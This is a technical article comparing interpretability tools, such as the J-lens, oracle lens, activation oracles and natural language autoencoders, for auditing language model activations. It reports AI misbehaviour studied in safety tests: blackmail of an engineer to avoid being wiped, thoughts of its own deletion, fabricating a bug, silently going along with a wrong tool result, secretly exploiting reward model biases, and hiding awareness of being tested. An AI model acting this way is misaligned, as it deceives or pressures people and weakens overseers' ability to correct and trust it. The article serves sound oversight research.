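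A list of single tokens can't show which word a negation applies to. *Safe*, *not* and *dangerous* fit both "safe, not dangerous" and "dangerous, not safe". The list also can't show the model's attitude to a concept. *France* can appear because the model is about to name France or because it has been told to name some other country. The most awkward case for auditors is *fake*, which appeared in Opus 4.5's lists when the model distrusted its search results and in Opus 4.6's when the model was fabricating a bug. Auditors have to use the transcript to tell whether the model has noticed a deception or is carrying one out.

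A list also can't show whether its tokens are separate items or together describe one thing. When Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a long list of animals, the readout after *shark* already contained *whale*, *fish* and *ocean*. After a few more animals, nearly all 80 in the list ranked in the top 25 at some middle layer, including those the model hadn't read yet, so the readout can't be taken as the model's memory of the list. Gurnee and colleagues think the model was representing the category, which the J-lens shows as many individual animals.

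Gangloff found a related loss in mathematics, in a test that did not use token lists. The average-based directions for two concepts reflected how closely the concepts are related, but not which one includes the other. For example, they did not reflect that every group is a monoid but not every monoid is a group. The models do represent something similar, since a probe could tell whether a given object, such as the integers, is an instance of a given structure, and so could directions averaged over questions about such objects.

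### What the top ten leave out

The outputs for the two biting sentences differ only in the score of *leash*. The ranking doesn't show who bit whom, but someone who knows the lens vectors and all four scores can work it out. Subtracting the contributions of *dog* and *man* from the *leash* score of 1.65 leaves 0.2, so the fourth entry must be 1, which means the dog did the biting.

The same argument applies to real models. For a lens without an added constant, and with normalisation by root mean square,

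scores = M h / r, where M = W_U Γ T

Here r is the root mean square of T h. M has a row for every token and a column for every entry of the activation. If M has full column rank, meaning that no column is a weighted sum of the others, two different vectors can't produce the same scores, so the full set of scores determines h / r exactly. Gurnee and colleagues report that J-lens vectors typically span the whole residual stream.

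A ranking of the full vocabulary would contain a lot of information about the activation, even without scores. The order of each pair of tokens shows which side of a boundary the activation lies on, and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens has about 8.2 billion pairs. Most of the loss therefore comes from cutting the list short and from people's inability to interpret the full ranking.

A ranked list of ten tokens can hold far less information than the activation it comes from. Llama-3.1-8B has 128,256 tokens, so picking one takes log₂ 128,256 ≈ 17 bits, and a list of ten holds at most about 170 bits. The activation has 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits, which is nearly 400 times as many. A vast number of different activations must therefore share the same top ten. The ratio doesn't measure how much meaning is lost, because both figures are upper limits. Real lists are much more predictable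 than random draws, and an activation's entries are correlated and partly noise.

The argument from full rank has some exceptions:

- Normalisation discards the activation's length, which can matter to the model, because an update from a later layer turns a short activation further than a long one.
- Some models, including GPT-2, also subtract the average of the entries during normalisation, which loses one more number.
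- Where the J-lens vectors nearly collapse into a small subspace, as in Sonnet 4.5's early layers, M may have full rank only on paper.

The last exception is the most serious. Ostrow and colleagues write each J-lens vector as a mixture of the directions that J responds to, weighted by the singular values:

lens vector of token w = sum over i of σ_i · ⟨u_i, e_w⟩ · v_i

The v_i are directions in the earlier layer, the u_i are the matching directions in the final layer, and e_w is the token's output vector. If σ_i is tiny, the activation's component along v_i barely changes any token's score, and rounding can remove that change. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, scores between 8 and 16 are multiples of 0.0625, so a contribution of 0.001 usually disappears.

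### How much the scores retain in practice

Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues measured these losses in three models that accept images (*What do your logits know?*, 2026). They showed each model pictures of three to ten simple objects and asked for a one-word answer to a question such as "Is there a gray sphere in the image?" They then trained linear probes to recover other facts about the picture from the model's activations or from token scores. The table gives the results for Qwen3-VL-8B, where "target" means the object in the question.

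| What the probe received | Target's colour | Target's size | Average error in the number of other objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 12% | 50% | 2.00 |
| Activation from the best layer | 85% | 89% | 0.60 |
| Tuned-lens scores of "Yes" and "No" at every layer | 62% | 81% | 1.13 |
| Two final logits, "Yes" and "No" | 14% | 56% | 1.78 |
| About 70 top final logits | 85% | 81% | 1.27 |
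| About 550 top final logits | 85% | 87% | 0.84 |
| The same 550, with all but each reply's top 20 hidden | 48% | 67% | 1.55 |

The two logits that decide the answer retain almost no other information, but a few hundred more logits retain nearly as much about the target as the best activation does. The colour results partly reflect the question, which often included the colour. The models' logits also revealed properties of the target that were not in the question, though less accurately than those that were.

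The last two rows use the same tokens, so they isolate the effect of hiding all but the top 20 scores. Accuracy falls from 87% to 67% for size and from 85% to 48% for colour. Even these probes had more information than a person reading a list, because they received the scores themselves and not just the order of the tokens. They also learned from thousands of labelled examples what each combination of scores meant, so they could recognise a large sphere even if the word *large* was nowhere near the top.

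Fedzechkina and colleagues also compared tuned-lens scores with an equal number of final logits, about 70. The tuned-lens scores of "Yes" and "No" across all layers retained about as much information about the target as the final logits did, and generally more about the background. So a single token's scores across the layers can contain information that no one layer's list would show.

The activations were most informative in the middle of the network, but the tuned-lens logits from a single middle layer were almost always significantly worse predictors than the final logits. Part of this may be due to the lens, which the team trained on plain text although the models were processing images. Still, the result suggests that the top logits summarize activations poorly in the layers where people most want to use them.

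### What a fixed map cannot label

The scores can together contain information that no single token's score expresses. Suppose two entries of an activation record the answers of two witnesses, with 1 for yes and −1 for no. The witnesses agree in the cases (1, 1) and (−1, −1). A lens with one fixed vector per token can't give *agree* a high score in both cases, because the score for (−1, −1) is the negative of the score for (1, 1). Adding a constant to the score doesn't help, because it would raise the score just as much when the witnesses disagree. An MLP in a later layer can easily detect agreement from these two entries.

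In this example, the list may not show the agreement because the model hasn't computed it yet, which wouldn't be a fault of the list. But a list can also miss something the model has already computed. If the model stores it along different directions in different contexts, averaging can hide it. Ostrow and colleagues prove that a direction the J-lens responds to strongly may account for almost none of the variation in the activations, or almost all of it. The strength of the response therefore doesn't indicate how much of an activation the lens has captured.

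*How to track your tangent space* (2026) gives some evidence about what averaging removes. Real activations don't fill the whole space. Similar activations differ from one another along some directions, called tangent, and hardly at all along the others, called normal. The average Jacobian lost more of its tangent part in later layers, particularly in the Qwen and Llama models, because the effects in different contexts cancelled. Much of the J-lens's explanatory power came from the normal part. The cancellation is strongest in late layers, where readouts are usually clear, so the lens can miss something even when its list looks sensible.

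### A missing token is weak evidence

The list can omit a concept that the model uses, and the clearest cases come from grammar. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in which the next word should be an adjective. The model supplied "unacceptable", yet neither *adjective* nor *adj* reached the top ten anywhere in the passage. When they asked the model which part of speech would come next, such words appeared at three positions in the same text. Results were similar for verb tense and dialect. For example, the model continued a British passage with "colour" whether or not the list named the dialect.

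Gurnee and colleagues used a probe to confirm that the activations contained information about past tense. They built a direction for past tense from real sentences and removed the part of it that lay in J-space. A past-tense sentence moved the activations about six standard deviations along this direction, but *past* stayed far down the J-lens list.

*Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (Oskin, 2026) reports the same mismatch in a model designed to be easy to read, whose internal units respond either clearly or not at all. In its MLP layers, 78% of the units were selective detectors, but only about half wrote something that a tuned lens could decode into a recognisable category of words. The rest tended to involve abstract concepts, which the model carried through its middle layers in a form that matched no token and that became readable only near the output. An ordinary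 model might behave differently.

A concept can be missing from one lens's list and present in another's, as with the unnamed sport in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*. Two ways of using the same lens can also disagree. A concept counts as part of J-space only if its vector is among the few that best rebuild the activation, so a low rank isn't the same as being outside J-space. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.24 between a concept's rank and its weight in that reconstruction, and the weight was exactly zero in 90.9% of activations. A concept with zero weight can still rank first, as *France* did in the first toy model for an activation built entirely from *Paris* and *the*.

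How strongly a missing token suggests that a concept is absent depends on how often the lens lists the concept when it is present. Suppose, for illustration, that a concept is present in half of all cases, and a lens lists it 60% of the time when it is present and 1% of the time when it isn't. The probability that the concept is present rises from 50% to 98% if the token appears, but falls only to 29% if it doesn't. For a concept with no one-token name, which the lens might list only 10% of the time when it is present, a missing token lowers the probability from 50% to 48%. Researchers who report that a token was absent rarely know the real rates.

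What these lists miss matters most for safety monitoring. Gurnee and colleagues think J-lens lists could flag transcripts for review, but they don't claim that every sophisticated plan must show up in them. A plan's key concept might have no single-token name. And if training had reinforced a harmful behaviour until it became automatic, the model might carry it out without using J-space.

A missing token is more informative if the same lens has found the concept in the same model on a similar prompt. In the line-width test, the J-lens listed numbers when Sonnet 4.5 had to report the width of a passage, so their absence when the model only continued the text is evidence about the model and not just about the lens. The absence still shows only that the width wasn't in a form the lens could read.

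## What do multi-token readers add, and what do they cost?

One of Anthropic's safety tests gives a model information that it will soon be wiped and that the man responsible is having an affair, then checks whether the model will blackmail him. On a transcript from this test, the J-lens lists fragments such as *black* and *ext*, while a multi-token reader can return *blackmail him by revealing*. Some multi-token readers are small extensions of a lens, and others are language models that write whole paragraphs about an activation. Readers that can write more freely can express more, but they usually take more compute and can more easily produce unsupported claims.

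Of the multi-token readers, the Future Lens (2023) differs least from a single-token reader. It still returns tokens, but *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes it as targeting later positions in the text. If it returns *New* for one position and *York* for the next, a person can combine them into the name. Because these tokens are predictions of upcoming text, they may omit a concept that the model uses but never writes.

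### The template lens: one vector per word

The template lens also compares an activation with a list of fixed vectors, but each vector stands for a whole word. Gurnee and colleagues began with about 12,700 common words. For each word, Claude wrote short passages that lead up to it and stop just before it, without using it anywhere. The researchers ran the model on these passages and averaged its activations at the last position. The word's vector is

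t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ_w − μ)

Here μ_w is the word's average activation, μ is the average for the other words, Σ is the covariance of the activations, and λ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. Subtracting μ removes what all the passages have in common. Multiplying by the inverse covariance, called whitening, gives less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot.

Suppose the average for *blackmail* differs from μ by 2 in one entry and by 1 in another, and that these entries have variances of 4 and 0.25. Ignoring λ, the whitened vector is (0.5, 4). The first entry gets less weight despite its larger shift because a shift of 2 is only one standard deviation for that entry, while a shift of 1 is two standard deviations for the second.

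On the blackmail transcript, the template lens lists *blackmail* itself. Swapping its vectors can also change the model's answer. One question asks where the composer of *Swan Lake* and *The Nutcracker* came from, without naming him. The model normally says "Russian", but it said "German" after the researchers replaced the Tchaikovsky vector with the Beethoven vector. The reverse swap worked on a question about Beethoven.

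On the 126 multi-step questions, the J-lens did worse on longer concepts, but the template lens did about equally well on concepts of one to four tokens. Its swaps also worked about equally well regardless of concept length across 112 pairs, 59 of them with multi-token concepts. For single-token concepts, the two lenses were about equally good. The template lens was slightly worse at readouts and somewhat better at swaps on these questions, but the order reversed on an older set of 50. So the template lens has an advantage only on words that the tokeniser splits.

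The template lens learns from activations just before a word, so it picks up anything that predicts the word, whether or not the model uses it. By Stein's lemma, it would be roughly equivalent to the J-lens if activations were Gaussian, but they are not. Like the tuned lens, the template lens sometimes skips to the answer in early layers.

At the final layer, it also ranked the word the model was about to write in the top ten only 67% of the time, even though the test counted only words on the list. A few words rank high on many unrelated transcripts, so Gurnee and colleagues filter them out.

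Each word also takes a few hundred runs of the model, so the whole list takes about 3.8 million runs at 300 per word. By comparison, a J-lens on gpt-oss-120b takes 2.88 million backward passes for the whole vocabulary, or about 14 per token.

### Completing the fragments

Gong and colleagues avoid a fixed list of words by having the model complete the fragments that an ordinary lens finds. Their Concept Lens works in four steps:

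1. Take tokens from a J-lens or R-lens list, including some from further down, as possible first tokens of a concept.
2. Give the model the original text and one of these tokens, and let it complete the concept. *Black* might become *black hole*.
3. Put each candidate into a fixed prompt that tells the model to remember it and then states that Paris is the capital of France. Average the activations over that statement, after subtracting what they normally contain.
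4. Rank the candidates alongside single tokens by how well their vectors match the original activation.

The third step gives a vector for the whole phrase, because the candidate is the only part of the prompt that changes. Gong and colleagues tested this on the 500 split words for which averaging the fragments' vectors had worked at most 67% of the time. The new vectors matched the right word in 98.0–99.8% of cases.

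Gong and colleagues then tested the method on 2,400 questions with multi-token hidden concepts. Averaged over five models, the right concept reached the top ten for 36.6% of questions when the clues came from the J-lens and 54.5% when they came from the R-lens, compared with 21.7% for the template lens. When the researchers added the right concept to the candidates, it reached the top ten for 80.2–98.8% of questions, so most failures happened because the model never proposed it.

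The prompt helps generate the candidates, so only the ranking in the last step is evidence about the activation. This ranking can still be informative. Gong and colleagues gave a model two versions of a problem about people's ages, one of which contradicted itself. The model answered both with "Noor is the youngest", but the Concept Lens listed *contradiction between the statements* for the contradictory version and *youngest person* for the other.

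### The oracle lens: free phrases, fixed vectors

The oracle lens needs neither a word list nor first-token clues. Gurnee and colleagues built it for Claude Haiku 4.5 with two additional models. The reconstructor learns from template vectors to turn any phrase into a vector, and the researchers then freeze it. The oracle takes an activation and writes several phrases. Reinforcement learning rewards it when a weighted sum of the phrases' vectors comes close to the activation:

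h ≈ a₁ r(phrase 1) + … + a_K r(phrase K), with no a below zero

Here r is the frozen reconstructor. After training, the phrases explain an average of 31% of the whitened variance at positions in the assistant's turns in new transcripts.

The published examples mostly give ten phrases of four tokens each. In the blackmail scenario, the phrases at an ordinary word in an email's sign-off included *expose his affair and* and *personal leverage over him*. For code with a bug, they included *delete keys while iterating* and *TypeError: dictionary changed*, which describe the mistake and the error it would cause. A token list could contain *delete*, *keys* and *error*, but it couldn't show how those words are related.

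At most positions, the phrases look like predictions of upcoming text. At full stops, line breaks and the ends of messages, they often read like comments on the situation. At the timestamp of the email about the planned wipe, one phrase was *This would be equivalent to my own deletion*. When Gurnee and colleagues had the model continue from that point, it generated only ordinary text such as "2 hours ago".

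They think the difference comes from the activations, because the oracle's training doesn't treat these positions differently. This is plausible, but the first-person wording is weaker evidence than it looks. The reconstructor learned from phrases in the assistant's own replies, so such wording would be natural for the oracle anyway.

### Asking a model about an activation

Patchscopes, which Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced in 2024, inserts the activation into a second prompt, such as one that asks for a description, and lets a language model continue the text. It uses no fixed vectors. The method takes almost no preparation, but the model hasn't been trained to read activations this way. Gong and colleagues cite a 2026 finding that familiar word associations can override the information in the inserted activation.

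Activation oracles add the missing training. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained copies of a model to answer questions about its activations, such as whether a text is positive. The question comes with placeholder tokens. At each placeholder, the method adds an activation v to the oracle's own activation h, scaled to the same length:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The training data had about a million examples of three kinds. Some asked about instructions given to the assistant, such as talking like a pirate. Others asked yes-or-no questions about a text. The rest asked the oracle to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the activations. This third kind needs no labels and works with any text. Training took 10 GPU-hours for an 8-billion-parameter model and 90 for a 70-billion-parameter model.

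Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on models altered to hold secrets, though the oracles' training had included no activations from such models. On 20 models trained to hint at a secret word, as in the game Taboo, the oracle identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the model, which was based on the logit lens. On models that follow a hidden, encoded instruction, the oracle scored 59% and the best earlier method of this kind scored 52%. The oracle received the activations for the whole prompt at once, so these results don't show how much it can get from a single activation.

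In another test, the researchers trained models on facts about invented people and gave the oracle activations from a prompt containing only a person's name. On open models, the oracle got about 14% of the facts right, compared with 5% for the untrained Patchscopes version. On Claude Haiku 3.5, it got 35%. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle may reconstruct the text around an activation and answer from that. Reconstruction wouldn't have helped here, because the facts weren't in the text.

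A concept can be present in an activation even if an oracle doesn't mention it, just as it can be when its token is missing from a list. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes oracles that developed blind spots for specific concepts after further training.

### Natural language autoencoders

To use an activation oracle, a researcher has to know what to ask. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation without a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced the method in May. It uses two models, both of which start as copies of the one under study. The verbaliser writes a description of the activation, and the reconstructor tries to recover the activation from that description alone. Their score is the share of variance explained:

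FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − reconstruction‖²) / (average of ‖h − mean activation‖²)

Always guessing the mean activation gives 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1.

In the first stage of training, Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and writes down what a language model would probably be thinking about at the end of each. The verbaliser learns to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. This usually gives an FVE of 0.3–0.4. In the second stage, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of each activation, and reinforcement learning favours those that allow the best reconstruction, while the reconstructor keeps learning. The finished NLAs reached an FVE of 0.6–0.8.

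Anthropic has used NLAs to audit models before release. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to prompts written in English. The NLA descriptions repeatedly described the user as really a native Russian speaker, even before the prompt mentioned vodka. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore suspected faulty training examples, and they found some in which the prompt was in English but the reply was still in the original language. A lens might have listed *Russian*, but it couldn't have expressed that this was the user's native language.

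In another case, the researchers rigged a tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer is 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. J-lens lists for similar behaviour had contained *hiding* and *secret*, which suggest an intention to deceive. The NLA descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on that answer. They mentioned deception only where the model gave its answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that it had noticed the conflict but hadn't planned to deceive. A separate analysis of its internal features also found that it had calculated the answer early.

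NLAs can also reveal suspicions that a model doesn't write down. The researchers took NLA descriptions at 50 random positions in each transcript from 16 evaluations and counted the transcripts where any description mentioned being tested. In ten of the evaluations, these made up more than 5% of transcripts, and in seven of those ten the model never wrote that it suspected a test. On the blackmail test, however, the NLA detected suspicion less often than the model wrote it. Even descriptions of tokens right next to the written suspicion didn't mention it.

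A more demanding test used a model that, like the one whose J-lens lists had contained *reward* and *bias*, secretly exploits supposed biases in the systems that score it during training. The NLA's descriptions mentioned "known reward model biases" and sometimes named the invented study where the model had learned about them. An automated auditor without access to the model's training data found the cause of the behaviour using only the NLA and conversations with the model.

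But the NLA in this test started as a copy of the suspect model, so it already had some of that model's knowledge. The result also depended on the layer. An NLA trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned individual biases but not the scoring systems behind them.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested whether descriptions can reveal things a model knows but doesn't report. They asked Qwen3-8B for the age of a blog's author, the period in which a book was written, and the native language of an essay's author. For almost all of 32 ways of asking, the model answered more accurately from NLA descriptions of four to eight activations than from the text itself. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen3-8B from the text alone. Descriptions of a small model's activations may therefore add little when a stronger model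 can read the same text.

### Confabulation

Confabulation is fluent text that the activation doesn't support. For a passage about a historical dynasty, an NLA may name a king the passage doesn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that false claims about the text were common, though most were related to its subject. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than names and quotations, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more often true.

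Training for reconstruction doesn't prevent such errors. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation and still describe it wrongly. For example, if the verbaliser writes a certain king's name whenever a text is about his dynasty, the reconstructor can learn that the name stands for the dynasty, and the verbaliser gets the full reward despite the false claim.

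The oracle lens's frozen reconstructor may help here. Suppose the activation, measured from the average, is (2, 0), and the frozen vectors are (1, 0) for *dynasty records* and (0.6, 0.8) for the king's name. On its own, the king's name fits best with a weight of 1.2, which gives (0.72, 0.96) and explains 36% of the activation's squared length. *Dynasty records* with a weight of 2 explains all of it. Adding the king's name to that can only make the match worse, so its best weight is zero.

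A reconstructor that trained alongside the verbaliser could simply learn to turn the king's name into (2, 0). The frozen one can't, so the oracle gets a better reward for the accurate phrase. The protection is only partial, since the king's name still earns 36% if the oracle never tries anything better. The reconstructor is also a trained model and could assign a poor vector to an unfamiliar phrase. Gurnee and colleagues only suspect that the oracle lens confabulates less than an NLA, and they found that it reconstructs activations considerably less well. (Its 31% isn't directly comparable with an NLA's 60–80%, because whitening gives more weight to directions in which activations vary little.)

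It is unclear whether longer training makes NLAs confabulate more. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed about the same. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) reports that unsupported details increased as the descriptions became more useful for predicting the model's behaviour. The first result comes from Claude models and the second from open models, and the measures differ. The second paper proposes Flow-NLA, which trains on the whole range of activations that fit a description instead of a single one. Flow-NLA kept the gains in usefulness while slowing the growth of unsupported details.

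Even apart from false claims, an NLA's descriptions can become less useful as its reconstruction improves. When Bazzani and Mossing trained NLAs for 500 steps, all the NLAs' scores rose during the first 100. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became worse at revealing how the model solved maths problems and when a book was written. An NLA can reconstruct an activation well by repeating the text that produced it, in which case an auditor learns nothing new.

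Bazzani and Mossing directly reduced false claims by having another model reward true statements about the text and penalise false ones during the last 50 steps of training. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague. Even those 50 steps made the NLA less sensitive to concepts they had added to the activations. This method also can't directly correct claims about the model's thinking, because the text doesn't show whether those claims are true.

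Another problem with activation oracles is that the question can suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewording could change their oracles' scores by ten percentage points in either direction. Karvonen and colleagues' oracles also tended to answer even when they had little information.

Although a ranked list can't contain an invented sentence, people can still read too much into it. Someone who sees *fake* and *secret*, for example, may infer a plan to deceive that the activation doesn't contain. An NLA produces a written interpretation, so readers can easily check at least its claims about the input text.

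### What the extra words cost

The methods differ greatly in how much work they need:

| Reader | Output | Preparing it for a new model | Each reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| J-lens | Ranked tokens | One matrix per layer | One extra matrix multiplication |
| Template lens | Ranked words from a list | A few hundred model runs per word | One inner product per word |
| Concept Lens | Ranked phrases and tokens | A fitted lens and light calibration | Writing and scoring candidates |
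| Oracle lens | Several short phrases | Template vectors and two trained models | Writing the phrases and fitting their weights |
| Patchscopes | Free text | Choosing a prompt | Writing a continuation |
| Activation oracle | An answer to a question | 10–90 GPU-hours in the 2025 tests | Writing an answer |
| NLA | A few short paragraphs | 576 GPU-hours for the second stage on a 27-billion-parameter model | Writing about 500 tokens |

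The NLA figure comes from a run on Gemma-3-27B that took a day and a half on 16 GPUs. The compute needed to use an NLA can matter more than the compute needed to train it. Describing every position in a 10,000-token transcript at just one layer requires generating about five million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider much longer transcripts impractical. A J-lens can read the same transcript at every layer with far less compute.

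One way to save compute is to average the activations over a stretch of text and describe only the average. Bazzani and Mossing found that this helps when the information is spread out. When Qwen3-8B had invented a result, the descriptions revealed this more often as the averaging window grew, until the window was longer than the invented passage. But the secret word in Taboo models showed up mostly at the start of a reply, so averaging diluted it. Another sensible approach is to search the whole transcript with a lens and use an NLA only where the lens's token list looks interesting, though this could miss concepts that the lens can't express as single tokens.

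### Both kinds on the same task

So far, few papers test single-token and multi-token readers on the same task, and those that do often score them in ways that can't be compared. *How to train your model organism* (2026), for example, uses both an activation oracle and the logit lens to look for hidden quirks in models. It scores the oracle by how relevant its description is and the logit lens by how much probability it gives to relevant tokens. These scores can show whether one model is easier to audit than another, but not which reader is better.

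Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, compared both kinds of reader on the same measure. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to add the symbol § to its answer when it recognised a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. The symbol showed which prompts the model had treated as tests. They then tried to predict the symbol from activations taken before the model began to reason, using methods built on the original model.

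For the J-lens, they compared the probability of words about testing with that of words about real use. They asked the activation oracle whether the model believed it was in an evaluation or in deployment. The table gives the chance that a random prompt with the symbol scored higher than a random prompt without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing:

| Prompts | J-lens | Linear probe | Activation oracle |
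|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real user chats) | 0.821 | 0.794 | 0.562 |
| BBH (a capability benchmark) | 0.777 | 0.850 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.657 | 0.512 | 0.702 |
| Triggers | 0.516 | 0.527 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.717 | 0.661 | 0.632 |

The J-lens has the best median, but it isn't the best on every set, and on Triggers all three methods score close to chance. The BBH scores are hard to interpret because the first word of the prompt alone predicts the symbol almost perfectly (0.973).

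The J-lens also had more chances to do well. Donnelly and colleagues tried 22 ways of scoring the J-lens, 18 ways of scoring the oracle, and ten probes, and the table shows the version of each with the best median on these same prompts. Another J-lens version, based on Anthropic's readout, had a median of only 0.531. Donnelly and colleagues conclude that none of the three methods can reliably detect this kind of hidden awareness. They didn't test an NLA, so we don't know whether its longer descriptions would do better on this task.

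## How can a reading be checked?

Suppose an auditor scrolls through the token lists for a transcript and finds *fake* in one of them. Before asking what the word means, the auditor needs to know how easily it could have appeared by luck. If every token in a vocabulary of 128,256 is equally likely to reach the top ten, the chance of finding a given token in a given list is

10 / 128,256 ≈ 0.0078%

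But a grid with 60 layers and 200 positions has 12,000 lists. If the lists are independent, the chance of at least one hit depends on how widely the auditor searched:

| Search | Expected hits | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| One word in one list | 0.00008 | 0.008% |
| One word at one position, all 60 layers | 0.005 | 0.5% |
| One word in the whole grid | 0.94 | 61% |
| Any of ten words in the whole grid | 9.4 | over 99.9% |

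An auditor who would have been just as interested in *fraud*, *secret*, *trick* and a few similar words is in the last row.

Neither assumption holds for real lists. Words that suit the text are far more likely to appear than others. On the data Ni and Zou used to set up their test for Qwen3.5-4B, a control entity was in the top 100 about 2–5% of the time. If all tokens were equally likely, the rate would be 0.04–0.08%, depending on the vocabulary, so the real rate was at least 25 times higher. The controls came from the same category as the hidden step, and a question about a country presumably raises the scores of many countries.

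The lists aren't independent either, because neighbouring layers share most of their residual stream. If hits always came in runs of ten cells, the expected number in the grid would still be 0.94, but the chance of seeing any would drop to about 9%. An auditor who did see a run should count it as one piece of evidence, not ten. The 61% is therefore only a rough guide, probably too low for *fake* in a text about crime and too high for a word unrelated to the text.

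### Why some words keep turning up

Common words have a head start. On GPT-2, the final normalisation adds a constant that gives each token a fixed bonus or penalty, and this has a correlation of 0.66 with the logarithm of the token's frequency. Tokens with long lens vectors also have an advantage, since

score = length of the lens vector × length of the activation × cosine of the angle between them

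Vector length can have a large effect on the number of chance hits. Suppose the scores of irrelevant tokens follow a bell curve centered on zero, with a spread proportional to vector length. A token of ordinary length then needs a score about 3.8 standard deviations above average to reach the top ten of 128,256. For a token whose vector is 20% longer, that score is about 3.15 standard deviations above average, so the token reaches it ten times as often. Over the whole grid, the longer token would get more than nine chance hits instead of one.

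Gurnee and colleagues sometimes score a single word by cosine similarity, which removes the effect of length. Another correction compares a token with its own record on unrelated text:

adjusted score = (score − token's average score) / token's standard deviation

This deals with the fixed bonus as well as the length. It also helps with junk tokens that rank high on almost every text.

Some J-lens lists make no sense, even in the middle layers, where the lens works best. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether these lists are noise, concepts without a single-token name, or real content that they fail to recognise, and they haven't measured how common they are. Reporting only the readable lists makes the lens look more reliable than it is.

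Echoes of the prompt are harder to correct for, because they really are in the activation. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* describes a test in which an activation oracle, a multi-token reader, had to explain why a model had backtracked in its reasoning. When the experimenters changed the model's mistake, the oracle correctly changed its explanation in 8 of 15 cases, but each time it only restated a keyword from just before the activation it was reading. A lens that lists *fraud* three words after the text mentions fraud is equally weak evidence that the activation holds anything beyond the prompt. In *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) ask whether readers that write descriptions reveal how the model works inside or only what was in its input.

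### Decide what to look for

The easiest way to guard against lucky results is to choose the words, layers and positions before looking at the ranked lists, because choosing them afterwards can itself produce the result. When Donnelly and colleagues switched from a score based on Anthropic's word list to one based on a longer list, the J-lens's AUC for predicting the hidden test symbol rose from 0.676 to 0.821 on real user chats and from 0.542 to 0.777 on BBH. AUC is the chance that a random positive example outscores a random negative one. The longer list may be better, but a researcher who tries many word lists and reports only the best result will overstate what the lens can do on new data.

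*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) uses one list of 15 English and 35 Chinese words, such as *false*, *mistaken* and *bogus*, to measure whether Qwen3-8B treats a claim as untrue. It counts how many of these words are in the J-lens's top ten at every token the model writes, then averages over the response and over layers 16 to 28. The averaging prevents anyone from reporting only the tokens and layers that support their reading. An English-only list would have missed many hits, because the J-lens's lists for Qwen mix the two languages. But the word list also contains *confusing* and *misunderstanding*, so a muddled passage might raise the count without the model rejecting anything.

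An auditor often can't guess the right words, but a program can search for them in one set of transcripts, and the auditor can then test them on another. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) divides each piece of written reasoning into five stretches and searches a dictionary of 2,048 words. For every layer and stretch, it keeps the five words that score best, and it freezes the combined list before the evaluation. Freezing the list is essential because a search through 2,048 words would return five "best" ones even if the labels were random.

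Ni and Zou went further and recorded their hypotheses and layers in a file before running each model's test. They still changed their rules afterwards, but they made the changes on separate data and recorded each one. Their original cut-off of ten tokens selected no layers on Qwen3.5-4B, so they raised it to 100. On the larger Qwen model, their rule selected only layer 62 of 64, where the J-lens and the logit lens did equally well, so they wrote a new rule. Readers can see from this record that one of their validation checks would have failed under its original threshold, by 0.28 to 0.30.

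### Use controls that match

A control shows how often the word appears when the thing of interest is absent. *A topic detector not a lie detector* shows that a good control can be hard to choose. It describes a pilot attempt to detect when DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B was giving an officially approved answer in place of another one it represented internally. The experiment paired each of 95 sensitive questions with a harmless one of the same form. For example, it paired "Is Taiwan a sovereign, independent country?" with "Is Iceland a sovereign, independent country?"

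On proper nouns, the J-lens separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.97, compared with 0.72 for the logit lens. This is weak evidence that the J-lens detects lies, because questions about China that had nothing to do with the sensitive issues already produced 89% of the signal. Iceland matched the grammar of the question but not its topic. Over all types of word, the AUC was only 0.55.

The experimenter then trained the model on 17,439 approved answers, expecting the signal to fall as the model came to accept them. The signal instead rose to 130% of its original level on relevant words and 115% on irrelevant ones. The pilot covers one model and one broad topic, with a single run per condition, and the training may have changed only the model's outputs. Still, the result is a good reason to include controls on the same topic and repeat them after every round of training.

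Control words serve the same purpose within a single prompt, as *Norway* did for *Spain* in the debates. A positive control, where the concept is known to be present, is also useful because a failure to find the concept counts against the reader. Ni and Zou tried to read an agent's private multiple-choice answer, but the reading failed this check and they rightly abandoned it.

### Compare lenses, then change the activation

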